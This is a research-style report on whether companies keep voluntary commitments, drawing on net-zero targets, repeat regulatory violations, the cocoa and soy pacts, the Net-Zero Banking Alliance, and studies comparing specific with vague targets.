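On this evidence, we can infer something about what kind of company makes a net-zero pledge, but so far not much about what the pledge itself has changed. The period is short, though. A pledge for 2050 has required little of companies yet, and they can postpone most of the work for years without breaking it.

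### Do earlier results predict later ones?

A company's progress on its current pledge gives some warning of a miss. In the study of 2020 targets, companies that failed were significantly more likely than successful ones to have been behind schedule in earlier years, and so were companies whose targets disappeared. When a company falls behind and then stops mentioning the target, there is good reason to suspect a miss.

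Jiang and colleagues give each company a single outcome, so their data can't show whether the result of one pledge predicts the result of the next. There is better evidence on which companies make demanding promises in the first place. David Freiberg, Jody Grewal and George Serafeim studied science-based targets, which, as Grewal explains, must match the pace of cuts needed to keep global warming below 2°C. They found that many companies with such targets already had a superior record on carbon before adopting them, according to *The Impact of Carbon Targets* (Sun, Jia and Oliva, 2025). Sun and colleagues also cite research showing that companies achieved many science-based targets in the year the targets were approved, so some of these promises required little or no further change.

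Interviews provide similar evidence. World Resources Institute's *Setting Science-Based Emissions Targets* describes five companies with science-based targets, all with a history of meeting ambitious targets. But the institute interviewed only companies it regarded as successful, so the interviews can't show how much a good history improves the odds of success.

A company that misses its pledges may still make new ones. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues describe the American electricity company Xcel Energy, which promised to cut its emissions per unit of output by 7% between 2004 and 2012 and missed that target. In 2015 it promised to cut its total emissions to 23% below their 2005 level by 2017, and missed again. In 2018 it promised a cut of 80% by 2030. The two misses justify some doubt about the third promise, but they are little help in judging how much, because the cost of replacing coal with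 wind and solar power changed a great deal over those years.

### What repeat lawbreaking shows

There is much more research on companies that repeatedly break the law. Legal duties differ from voluntary pledges because companies don't choose them and authorities can punish violations. But inspectors and courts have recorded violations for decades, so researchers can track whether the same companies comply on many occasions.

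*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that tracked companies over time. Several found that earlier offending predicts later offending, and many found that a small group of companies commits a disproportionate share of the offences. The criminologist Edwin Sutherland had described repeat offending in a 1949 study of 70 of the largest American corporations. Courts and commissions had imposed 980 sanctions on them over an average of about 45 years, and 68 of the 70 were repeat offenders.

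A more recent study, *Longitudinal patterns of regulatory violations in chemical corporations* (Kluin, Blokland and colleagues, 2025), covers 5,975 inspections from 2007 to 2021 at 567 Dutch companies that handle dangerous chemicals. Inspectors found at least one violation at 93.8% of the companies. The worst 11% of companies, with more than 40 violations each, accounted for about 34% of all violations but less than a fifth of the inspections, so more frequent inspections don't fully explain their records.

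When nearly every company has a violation, an observer learns almost nothing from finding one. The number and seriousness of violations are more informative, but they have to be judged against how many opportunities the company had to commit them. Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues cite a study in which companies with more facilities had more offences in total but a lower rate of offending. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the Texas Law Review, reports that repeat offenders among American public companies are much larger than other offenders, yet receive smaller fines. A track record should therefore be a rate, the number of times the company failed divided by the number of times it was tested.

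Records can also improve. One study cited in the Dutch chemical research followed 3,385 large American companies from 1996 to 2013 and grouped them by how their offending changed over time. Two groups offended rarely throughout, while a third began with many offences and then improved sharply. Another study, of 4,036 Dutch inland shipping companies, found one group whose violations stayed high and another whose violations fell. Anyone who assumed early on that the worst offenders in either sample would stay that way would have been wrong about some of them.

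The review by Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues includes a study of workplace safety at 55 American paper, oil and steel companies. Across companies, those with more past violations had more later ones. But when the researchers followed companies over time, more past violations were associated with fewer later ones. Both can be true because company A may always have more violations than company B, yet have fewer than usual in the years after a bad one. It may have fixed the problem after an inspection, or the bad year may have been partly due to bad luck that didn't recur. The comparison across companies is relevant for predicting which of two companies will do worse, but it would be misleading for predicting whether a company will do worse than its own average after a miss.

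Punishment doesn't reliably explain the improvement. *Pinpointing persistent polluters*, a study of companies that the Environment Agency pursued in England between 2000 and 2016, found that a fine after the first offence did not predict whether a company would offend again, but being a utility, a large company or a new company did.

### Unreliable companies and difficult promises

A company may repeatedly miss its pledges because it doesn't take them seriously, or because the same obstacle gets in the way each time. These explanations lead to different predictions, but an observer can't tell which is right from a list of misses on a single subject.

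Suppose that a fifth of companies miss 80% of their pledges and the rest miss 15%. The overall miss rate is then 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15% = 28%, about the same as the estimate for the 2020 targets. A company that has just missed one pledge belongs to the worse group with this probability:

P(worse group | one miss) = (0.2 × 0.8) / 0.28 ≈ 0.57

A company that has just missed a pledge has a chance of missing the next one of 0.57 × 80% + 0.43 × 15%, or about 52%. For a company that has just kept a pledge, the same calculation gives about 19%. All these figures except the overall rate are invented, but a single result can be quite informative if companies differ this much.

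If the worse group consists of careless companies, the 52% should also apply to their other promises, such as a pledge on workplace accidents. If it consists of companies for which cutting emissions is unusually expensive, a missed emissions target doesn't help predict whether they will keep an accident pledge, and the estimate for that pledge should go back to the base rate for its kind. If the obstacle then disappears, for instance because clean fuel becomes cheap, the earlier miss should no longer count against even their next emissions pledge.

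Criminologists make a similar distinction. Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps breaking the same rule probably has a specific problem, such as a lack of expertise in that area, while one that breaks many different rules more likely has a problem with its culture or structure. This test is also useful for pledges if the observer can find enough of them on different subjects.

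The evidence on emissions supports both explanations. In *Behind Schedule*, companies with above-average sales growth fell short by 11 percentage points on average, and those with slower growth by only 1. Fast growth raises emissions and makes a target harder to reach, even for a company that intends to meet it. FedEx has cited the limited supply of sustainable aviation fuel as a challenge for reaching its emissions goals, and every other airline and air freight company depends on the same supply. But companies within the same sector also differed widely, which an obstacle common to the sector can't explain. Among the Dutch chemical companies, too, sector was only weakly related to the pattern of violations. Differences in management may explain some of the variation, but so might company size or financial performance, which the data did not include.

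Comparing a company with its rivals can therefore help explain a missed target. If most rivals missed the same kind of target in the same years, the cause is more likely to be the target than the company. The company is the more likely cause if rivals with similar plants and growth met the target.

### The cocoa industry's deadlines

This comparison fails when a whole industry makes a promise together, as the chocolate industry did about child labour. In June 2001 the US House of Representatives voted to fund work on a label for chocolate made without child slavery. The industry opposed the label, and that September its trade associations signed the Harkin-Engel Protocol, a voluntary agreement negotiated by Senator Tom Harkin and Representative Eliot Engel. The industry promised that by July 2005 it would have standards for publicly certifying that cocoa had been grown without the worst forms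 of child labour, which include slavery and hazardous work.

The industry missed that deadline. The parties then agreed on a certification system that would cover half of the cocoa-growing areas of Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, the two largest producers, by July 2008. The industry fell short again, and the parties set a new deadline of the end of 2010 for covering both countries fully. A few months before that deadline, the companies, the two governments and the US Department of Labor adopted a different goal of reducing the worst forms of child labour in the two countries' cocoa sectors by 70% by 2020.

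They missed this goal by a wide margin. In a survey for the Department of Labor published in 2020, NORC at the University of Chicago estimated that 1.56 million children in the two countries were doing child labour in cocoa production. The share of children in farming households in cocoa-growing areas who did this work had risen from 31% to 45% in ten years.

The promise was hard to keep because most cocoa comes from very large numbers of small farms, whose owners are often poor and sell through intermediaries. The companies did not own these farms and often could not trace their cocoa back to them. They also had little reason to hurry, since the protocol had already helped them avoid a compulsory label and each missed deadline led to a new agreement instead of a law. Neither the difficulty nor the lack of pressure had changed since 2001, so an observer in 2010 had reason to doubt the 2020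 goal without knowing which mattered more. Knowing that would have helped predict whether the same companies would keep a promise about something within their own control, such as their packaging.

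## Are older commitments and early adopters more reliable?

The cocoa protocol was almost twenty years old when the industry missed its last target, so age doesn't guarantee that companies will keep a promise. Older commitments could still be more reliable on average. The closest direct evidence comes from a 1990s climate programme for American electric utilities, though it compares companies that joined early with companies that joined late, rather than older commitments with newer ones.

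### The Climate Challenge

In 1993 President Clinton promised to return American greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. Electric utilities feared regulation, and their trade associations agreed with the Department of Energy on the Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme that ran from 1995 to 2000. The department said openly that an effective voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary. Each utility set its own commitment for 2000 and reported its progress every year. Utilities could leave at any time and faced no penalty for falling short.

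Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large investor-owned utilities, which produced about 75% of the electricity sector's carbon dioxide. They classed the 62 utilities that signed up to the voluntary programme at its official ceremony in March 1995 as early joiners, and the 21 that signed between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998 as late joiners. The other 49 did not join. The early joiners had helped to negotiate the programme's rules.

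Because utilities chose whether to join, Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated how likely each one was to join early, join late or stay out, based on factors such as its size, its investment in pollution controls and its state's politics. They then used these probabilities, along with the utility's fuel mix, the age of its plants and other control variables, to explain its carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour from 1996 to 2000. The table gives the estimated differences from utilities that stayed out, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

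| Group | Difference in tons of CO2 per megawatt-hour | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early joiners | −0.49 | −0.84 to −0.13 |
| Late joiners | +0.19 | −0.24 to +0.63 |
| All participants | −0.06 | −0.35 to +0.24 |

Only the early joiners differed significantly from the utilities that stayed out. The result for late joiners is based on 21 companies and is consistent with anything from a cut of about a third of the national average to a near doubling.

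The size of the early joiners' effect is hard to believe. Delmas and Montes-Sancho report a relative cut of 14.1%, against 1.6% for all participants, and these seem to be yearly averages. For a utility that started at the national average of 0.69 tons, a fall of 0.49 tons is a 70% cut in five years, even though the utilities in the sample got most of their power from fossil fuels. The equation also omits each utility's emission rate before the programme. If the kind of utility that joined early had been cleaner all along, the estimated cut could include part of that earlier difference.

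The estimate for all participants is also oddly far from the estimate for early joiners, who made up three quarters of the participants. Weighted by the number of companies, the estimates for early and late joiners average about −0.31, but the combined model gives −0.06. The two models predict participation in different ways and the margins of error are wide, so these results don't contradict each other, but the gap does suggest that they depend a good deal on how the first step is set up. The study is decent evidence that early joiners did better than late ones, but its estimates of how much better are unreliable.

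### Why the early joiners were different

Early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they spent more on proceedings before regulators. The odds of joining early rather than staying out were about 2.4 times as high for members of the main trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, and about 2.8 times as high for utilities among the four largest sellers in a state. Early joiners had also invested more in air pollution controls, while late joiners had invested less than the companies that never joined.

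Delmas and Montes-Sancho attribute the difference in emissions to these circumstances. Utilities under political pressure had the most to gain from heading off regulation, and they needed real cuts to make the voluntary approach credible. Those that had already started to reduce emissions hoped to get credit for those cuts if the government later introduced tradable permits.

Utilities that joined later attracted less attention. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had already pledged cuts equal to almost half of what the United States had promised at the 1992 world environmental summit, so a newcomer could assume the programme would look successful without its help. By then staying out could be embarrassing. One nonprofit put the utility Virginia Power on its list of the country's worst polluters partly because it had not joined. A company can avoid that kind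 of embarrassment by signing, whether or not it then changes anything.

This is evidence about who joins early, and only very weak evidence about whether commitments grow stronger with age. Seven of the 18 late agreements date from the end of 1995, less than a year after the ceremony, so many of the late commitments were only slightly newer than the early ones. Where the gap was larger, the early joiners also had more time to change their plants. A utility that signed in 1995 had five years before the programme ended, and one that signed in 1998 had two. The study also did not follow individual utilities to see whether they became more reliable from year to year, and, as in the sorting argument, one group can do better than another without any member of either group changing.

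Early joining is a proxy for pressure, visibility and previous effort, so the signing date is less useful for predicting compliance when those can be observed directly. The same applies to AI developers that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 rather than later. Founding members also warrant caution, because companies that help write the rules can make them easy to follow.

### Early and late adopters of management standards

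Earlier studies found a similar pattern in the spread of management methods. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) studied total quality management, a set of methods for improving how an organisation works, in more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters fitted the methods to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to copy the standard version and mainly gained legitimacy, meaning that others regarded them as properly run. Naveh, Marcus and Moon (2004) studied ISO 9000, an international quality management standard. According to Delmas and Montes-Sancho's summary, the first companies to adopt it outperformed the second wave because the first wanted to improve their performance, while the second were responding to outside pressure.

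These findings match those from the Climate Challenge on late adopters but differ on early ones. The early hospitals faced relatively little outside pressure and adopted the methods because they were useful, while the early utilities were under the most pressure. Early adoption can therefore reflect either practical need or close scrutiny. Only scrutiny is likely to matter for most safety commitments, because a company that holds back a dangerous product usually loses money, whereas a hospital benefits from running its wards better.

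Late joiners also did worse in WasteWise, a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to set waste-reduction goals and report on them each year. According to *Using the Threat of Scrutiny to Make Weak Voluntary Programs a Clearer Signal* (Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell, 2013), a 2005 study by Delmas and Keller found that companies outside the earliest group were more likely to join and then fail to submit the reports. The same was true of companies with no experience of such reporting and companies whose senior managers did not support the programme. Here too, the joining date would have been less useful to an observer who knew about the reporting experience and the managers' support.

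### Who leaves voluntary programmes, and when

There is much less research on leaving than on joining. *Join In . . . and Drop Out?* examined which companies stopped reporting to CDP, the source of the data on the 2020 targets, and tested whether transparency, effort and achievement kept companies reporting. Companies that were more transparent and put in more effort were more likely to stay. They may stay because leaving would waste the people they have hired and the systems they have built. The finding fits equally well with the explanation that companies that care more both work harder and stay longer.

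This also matters for the base rate for emissions targets, because Jiang and colleagues left out companies that had stopped reporting to CDP. If companies that put in little effort are more likely to stop reporting, the 61% figure somewhat overestimates how many of all the companies that set targets met them.

The timing of departures often depends more on a programme's rules than on the age of the commitment. Kayser and colleagues note that the United Nations Global Compact, under which companies promise to follow principles on labour, the environment and other subjects, expels those that fail to report on their progress. Exits from such a scheme will cluster after reporting deadlines. A researcher who plotted them against years of membership would see the exit rate rise and fall, and could easily mistake the effect of the deadlines for a change in the members' commitment.

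Companies may also leave because an event affects all of them at once. Early and late joiners then leave at about the same time, as happened with the Amazon Soy Moratorium and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In 2006 the companies that bought about 90% of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon agreed not to buy any from newly deforested land. Greenpeace had been campaigning against them, and their European customers were worried. The pact was meant to be temporary. The parties extended it for short periods until 2016, when they renewed it without an end date. They also moved the cut-off from July 2006 to July 2008, which allowed soy from land cleared between those dates.

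For most of its history, the pact looked like a model commitment. Satellites detected new clearing, traders had to stop buying from farms that broke the rule, and independent auditors reviewed the traders' supplier lists every year. In *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) report that almost a third of soy expansion in the Amazon came directly from clearing forest before the pact, but that this share then fell to nearly zero. They estimate a 35% reduction in deforestation over the first ten years in areas at risk from soy, though some of the clearing may have moved to other regions.

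This study has ties to WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, which helped to run the pact and defended it in court, but the traders' figures are broadly similar. Abiove (2024), the association of Brazil's soy traders and processors, stated that the area under soy in the Amazon grew from 1.41 million hectares in the 2006/07 harvest to 7.43 million in 2022/23. About 250,000 hectares of the 2022/23 total, or 3.4%, were on land cleared too late to qualify under the pact. That figure includes soy that the signatories may have refused to buy.

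So the traders had a long, good record under outside checks. The pact lasted through Jair Bolsonaro's presidency from 2019 to 2022, when the federal government weakened environmental protection. But keeping it seems to have cost the traders little. Farmers had plenty of land cleared before 2008, so production could grow without new deforestation, and Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside and outside the area it covered. Any burden fell mostly on landowners who wanted to clear more forest. Since nearly all the large buyers had signed, no trader lost much business to rivals that hadn't signed.

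Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, changed this with a 2024 law that withdrew tax benefits from companies whose environmental standards exceeded legal requirements. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The state estimated that companies in the pact received about 4 billion reais (some $740 million) a year in tax incentives, according to the Associated Press article *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation*. Meanwhile, the competition authority, CADE, was investigating whether the traders had acted as a cartel. In 2025 it called the pact anticompetitive, as de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner (2026) note in *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium*.

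Some traders changed their policies before the law took effect. Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group, reports that COFCO and Bunge removed all mention of the pact from theirs in December 2025. COFCO also set a new cut-off date of 31 December 2025, so its policy now accepted soy from land deforested in the previous 17 years. On 5 January 2026 Abiove announced that it was leaving the pact. Individual companies could have stayed in and given up the tax breaks, but Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) reports that by July the pact's website no longer listed any signatories.

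The tax law and the threat of an antitrust case arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. The Supreme Court's ruling of 12 August 2026 helps a little, because it removed one of the two obstacles. The court upheld the state tax laws, but it also found the pact constitutional and closed the antitrust proceedings, according to O Tempo's *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça e no Cade* (2026). Yet Abiove, in welcoming the ruling, still referred to the pact in the past tense, as Sá Pessoa (2026) reported in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*. This suggests that the tax money mattered more than the antitrust threat, though restarting a collapsed pact is also harder than maintaining one.

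The export market had been changing for longer. The traders signed in 2006 because they feared losing European customers. By 2026, Europe took less than 14% of Brazil's soy exports, according to the head of the Mato Grosso soy producers' association, which opposed the pact. China had become the largest buyer. This resembles von Stein's suggestion that treaties lose much of their force once the conditions that led states to sign them have gone.

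### The code on breast-milk substitutes

A much older code has survived but has not worked well. In May 1981 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted an international code on the marketing of breast-milk substitutes by 118 votes to 1. Under the code, manufacturers should not advertise infant formula to the public, give mothers free samples or promote their products through health workers. The code is a recommendation to governments, but it also makes manufacturers responsible for following it regardless of national law. Several manufacturers have published policies based on it, which fully qualify as written commitments.

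Nestlé, the largest manufacturer, promised to follow the code after a boycott that began in 1977. Campaigners called off the boycott in 1984 but resumed it in 1988, accusing the industry of supplying hospitals with free formula. In 2022, when the code was four decades old, WHO and UNICEF published a survey of 8,500 parents and pregnant women in eight countries. Just over half said formula companies had targeted them with marketing. Not all of this marketing broke a company's own promise, because many company policies are narrower than the code and leave out milks for older babies or apply strict rules only in poorer countries. Even so, the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies comply more as a rule gets older.

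One likely reason is that companies have always been tempted to break the code. Every newborn is a possible customer in a market worth tens of billions of dollars a year, so the temptation arises daily. Many governments have put only part of the code into law. A company can break it with few consequences and has no need to renounce it, so any table of surviving commitments would still include the code. The soy traders had less opportunity to do this because satellites and auditors made quiet violations risky. When their pact became expensive, they left it publicly.

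### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The UN-sponsored Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and later grew to more than 140. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030.

American politicians soon attacked the alliance. In October 2022 the attorneys general of 19 states demanded documents from the country's six largest banks about their membership, and Republicans in Congress later argued that such alliances broke competition law. All six banks left in December 2024 and early January 2025, between Donald Trump's election and his inauguration. Large Canadian and Japanese banks followed over the next few months. In April 2025 the remaining members loosened the requirement to match their lending to a warming limit of 1.5°C, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer. The alliance closed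 in October, four and a half years after it started.

Bank of America, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley were founding members, while Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo joined later in 2021. The founders stayed no longer than the others once the politics had changed. This is a very small test of early joining, with six banks and a few months between the two groups, but it does not support the idea that founders are more likely to stay.

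The alliance ended before any of the 2030 targets fell due, so its members dropped the joint commitment before its main test. The commitment appears to have had little effect while it lasted. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez found in a 2024 study that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut their lending to high-emitting sectors more than other banks had. Most of the banks that left kept their own climate targets, at least at first, though Wells Fargo gave up its 2050 goal about ten weeks after leaving. Most of the soy traders also still have their own deforestation policies. Members' individual promises can therefore outlast a joint scheme and need to be tracked separately.

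### Comparing the three codes

These three cases show that old commitments can fail. The soy pact had lasted 19 years when its members left, within days of the tax law taking effect. The breast-milk code is more than twice as old, and companies still break it. But three cases can't show how the risk of failure changes with age. They are well known partly because of how they turned out, and they differ in industry, monitoring and what they demanded.

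In both collapses, a change in law or politics made membership itself expensive, and opponents used competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. A company that makes a promise on its own is safer from an antitrust case, but the Mato Grosso law also penalises a single company that sets itself a stricter standard than the state's.

Age would have been a poor guide to either event. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for cases in which nothing else is known, puts the chance that something that has lasted n years will end in the next year at 1/(n + 2). At the end of 2024 this gave 1/20, or 5%, for the soy pact and 1/5, or 20%, for the banking alliance. Both were gone within about a year. The Mato Grosso legislature had already passed its law by the end of 2024, and the first American banks had left the alliance. Anyone who knew this could see what the next test would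 be and roughly what it would cost, and had good reason to make both estimates much higher.

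## Are specific commitments kept more often than vague ones?

The Amazon soy pact set a cut-off date for forest clearing, so the traders could not quietly reinterpret the pact when keeping it became expensive. If they had only promised to support responsible farming, they could have bought soy from newly cleared land without withdrawing their promise.

Precise wording can make a company more likely to keep a promise. A plant manager who must halve solvent emissions by 2028 knows what equipment to order and how much money to ask for, while one who must "care for the environment" doesn't. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham concluded from decades of research that people usually perform better with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best. Precision also lets outsiders see a breach, which makes breaking the promise riskier.

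But a precise promise is also easier to break. A company that promises a 50% cut and achieves 48% has failed, while one that promises "substantial" cuts and achieves 10% can claim success. Managers who are about to miss a target have a reason to change how they measure progress or to replace the target with another.

Specificity could also predict compliance without causing it. A company that fully intends to keep a promise loses little by stating it precisely, while a company with doubts has a reason to stay vague. Any link between precision and compliance would then partly reflect which companies choose precise wording, much as von Stein argued about treaties and the states that sign them.

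### Why vague promises seldom fail on paper

Counting broken pledges can't show which effect is stronger, because outsiders can rarely prove that a company broke a vague one. Suppose that keeping a vague pledge means doing what a reasonable reader would have expected, and that outsiders can prove 90% of the breaches of specific pledges but only 10% of the breaches of vague ones.

| | Specific pledges | Vague pledges |
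|---|---|---|
| Kept | 80 | 60 |
| Broken | 20 | 40 |
| Broken, and outsiders can prove it | 18 | 4 |
| Apparent compliance rate | 82% | 96% |

Companies break the vague pledges twice as often in this example, yet the vague pledges look more reliable. A company that always makes vague pledges will also build a cleaner track record than it deserves.

Studies of numerical targets, such as the research on emissions targets for 2020, can't show whether specific commitments are kept more often than vague ones, because they include no vague targets for comparison. It is more useful to compare what companies did after making specific or vague promises, whether or not anyone could tell if they had kept them.

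### Targets with and without numbers

American companies describe in their annual proxy statements what they pay their executives for, which makes it possible to compare specific targets with vague ones. Maas (2016), in *Do Corporate Social Performance Targets in Executive Compensation Contribute to Corporate Social Performance?*, followed 400 large companies from 2008 to 2012. Maas classed a target to reduce carbon dioxide emissions next year as soft, and a target to reduce them by 20% as hard. Companies with hard targets improved their social and environmental ratings by 0.17 points more in the following year than companies without any such targets, a fair amount given that the standard deviation of the yearly change was 0.39. Companies with soft targets did slightly worse than those with none, though the difference was only borderline significant. At most 37 of the 400 companies had a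 hard target in any one year, so the positive result depends on a small group.

A larger study, *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance* (Michaely, Schmid and Wang, 2024), found a similar pattern for emissions. It covered 30,314 pay reports from 2,808 American companies between 2006 and 2021. A pay scheme counted as explicit if it had at least one numerical target and a fixed formula linking targets to pay, and as implicit if the targets had no numbers or the board decided how much they were worth. Companies with explicit emissions targets emitted 20% less greenhouse gas relative to their size, while those with implicit targets showed no improvement. But for aims that are hard to measure, such as developing staff, companies with either kind of scheme had better ratings.

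These results can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the money, because an explicit scheme has both. Michaely and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect. Boards may also choose targets that executives can easily reach. In 2021 more than 70% of the companies with environmental or social pay targets met or exceeded all of them. Still, the exception for hard-to-measure aims makes sense. A company can measure its accident rate, but a number for "safety culture" might only count activities such as putting up posters.

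Even a precise commitment can measure the wrong thing. Some companies promise to cut their total emissions, and others make equally precise promises to cut emissions per unit of output or sales. A steelmaker that promises to cut emissions per ton by 20%, and does so while doubling its output, keeps its promise but emits 60% more. *Managing Carbon Aspirations* (Dahlmann, Branicki and Brammer, 2017) studied 1,335 companies that reported to CDP and found that having a target of any kind made no significant difference to a company's emissions. Targets for total emissions were associated with a yearly change in emissions about 2.2 percentage points lower, but per-unit targets were not associated with any reduction.

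About 95% of the observations came from companies with some kind of target, so the comparison with companies that had none is weak. Dahlmann and colleagues also measured success by total emissions, so a growing company could fully meet a per-unit target and still count as a poor performer. The measure is still reasonable, because total emissions affect neighbours and the climate.

Ioannou, Li and Serafeim (2016), in *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion*, found that companies completed a higher percentage of harder carbon targets than of easier ones. A higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean that more targets were met. A company that promises a 40% cut and achieves 36% has completed 90% of its target, and one that promises 5% and achieves 4% has completed 80%, but both have missed. Still, the result fits the finding that ambitious targets for 2020 failed no more often than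 modest ones. Companies that set difficult targets may be more serious about them.

Ioannou and colleagues also found that the advantage of difficult targets was smaller where companies offered money for meeting them. This seems to conflict with the results on executive pay, but Ioannou and colleagues compared hard targets with easy ones, while Michaely and colleagues compared explicit pay schemes with implicit ones.

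### Changing the number

A company can replace an inconvenient numerical target before it falls due. Callery and Kim (2023) found in *Evolving Practices of Corporate Carbon Target Management* that roughly half of active carbon targets change before the target year. The pressure to change them has probably not eased since. Morrison (2026) reported in *Climate Targets Face New Pressures* that 55% of sustainability executives surveyed in 2026 by the Conference Board, a business research group, named cost or financial return as likely to make their company adjust or delay a climate target.

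Some of these changes make a target look stricter while making it easier. Suppose a company has promised to cut emissions by 20% in five years, or 4 percentage points a year. It then announces a new target of 30% in ten years. The headline figure is higher, but the company now needs to cut only 3 points a year. Callery and Kim (2025), in *Set & Done?*, looked for such changes at 546 companies between 2011 and 2019. They were most common where the original target was very small or very large. Companies with small targets want to look more ambitious, and those with large ones are worried about missing them. Companies that had faced media controversy over their climate performance made fewer of these changes.

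*Do companies use long-term carbon targets to defer near-term action on emissions?*, a paper in the Journal of Management Studies, found that companies that loosened their targets in this way also increased their near-term emissions significantly more than others. Fordham University's news site, Fordham Now, reports that Kim's later research found that emissions grew even at companies that had strengthened their targets, because they also tended to give themselves more time.

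A company with a vague promise has no need to rewrite it, so frequent rewriting is partly a sign that precise promises constrain companies. Rewriting is also fairly easy to detect, because an observer who has kept the old wording can divide the promised cut by the number of years in each version and see whether the yearly cut went up or down.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to join a voluntary programme with unusually clear goals. Participants pledged to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995. The EPA reported that the programme had reached its goals a year early.

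Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall the program caused. The baseline year was three years before the launch, so companies got credit for cuts they had already made. Companies that joined may also have planned to cut emissions anyway. *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement* (Zhang and Khanna, 2020) lists several studies that found an effect, one that found an effect at individual plants but not at whole companies, and three that found no decline linked to participation.

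Zhang and Khanna's explanation is that the programme had opposite effects on different plants. Companies that joined got a better public image and probably fewer inspections, which gave them less reason to cut pollution. But they also risked accusations of greenwashing if they kept polluting heavily. Zhang and Khanna estimated the level of emissions above which this risk outweighed the benefits. Among plants that joined in the first year, those above that level emitted 55% less than they would have outside the programme, and those below it emitted 113% more. The average effect was a reduction of about 25%.

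The 113% increase is somewhat uncertain, because Zhang and Khanna estimated the dividing line from the data and found no such increase when they included plants that joined later. If the pattern is real, though, public scrutiny rather than the precision of the goals determined which plants made an effort, since all of them had the same numerical goals.

The EPA also discovered the limits of a goal that specified only a number. It wanted companies to prevent waste, for example by using less toxic solvents, but it gave equal credit for reductions achieved in any way. McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, examined about 12,000 plants. Because companies chose whether to join, they used the fact that the EPA had invited 600 companies first, which made those companies more likely to join. If the early invitation had no other effect on how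 a company handled its waste, any later difference between invited and uninvited companies must come from joining. The EPA chose the 600 for their high emissions, so McGuire and colleagues also controlled for earlier emissions, but this may not remove all the initial differences between the two groups.

They found that participation increased the use of nearly every method of reducing pollution while the programme ran. The strongest effect was on treating waste after producing it, which was the EPA's least preferred method. After the programme ended, the extra treatment continued but the extra prevention did not. Participants responded more to the goal the EPA wrote down than to the one it intended.

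### Health pledges in England and the United States

The Public Health Responsibility Deal, which the British government launched in 2011, was much vaguer. Food and drink companies, other employers and charities all had to accept five core commitments, which *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* reproduces. One was to "foster a culture of responsible drinking", and an observer could not have identified the date on which a brewer had failed to do this.

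Partners then chose more detailed pledges, which industry had helped to write. According to *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, an evaluation of the whole scheme, 16 of the 21 members of its main steering group represented major industries. Partners favored pledges to inform and educate customers over measures more likely to change what people bought, such as limits on marketing. The evaluators therefore expected most pledges to have little effect on health, even if companies kept them.

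In *Getting England to be more physically active*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) assessed whether the scheme had led to anything new by comparing the promised measures with the evidence on what works, then examining partners' published plans and progress reports. The same team studied the food and alcohol pledges and found that most of the measures companies reported were apparently or possibly under way before the companies signed, so a company could keep its pledge by describing what it already did. Many progress reports gave too little detail for the researchers to judge what had happened.

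*Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* lists a pledge by drinks companies that over 80% of products on the shelves would carry health information by December 2013. Both an audit for the industry and a later independent survey put the share at just under 80%. The independent researchers also found that the text was often too small to read easily, which the percentage did not measure. Because the pledge set a precise target, it is clear that the industry narrowly missed it, although the industry probably did more to keep this pledge than many companies did to keep their vaguer ones.

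England's earlier salt programme is an even clearer example of real change despite a missed target. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency set a goal of cutting average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 by 2010, and in 2006 it published targets for 85 types of food. It measured intake with repeated urine surveys, which don't depend on what companies report. Average intake had fallen only to about 8.1 grams by 2011. But *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* reports that the salt content of breakfast cereals fell by 57% between 2004 and 2011, and that of sweet biscuits by 25%. A public agency set these targets and monitored them closely, so their precision can't explain all of the reductions.

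By contrast, the American food industry easily beat a numerical target. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* describes a pledge by sixteen large manufacturers in the Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation to sell one trillion fewer calories a year in the United States by 2012 than in 2007, and 1.5 trillion fewer by 2015. In an independent evaluation, Shu Wen Ng, Meghan Slining and Barry Popkin (2014) combined sales records with the nutrition labels of individual products. They found that the companies sold about 60.4 trillion calories in 2007 and 54 trillion in 2012. This fall of 6.4 trillion was more than four times the 2015 goal and came three years early.

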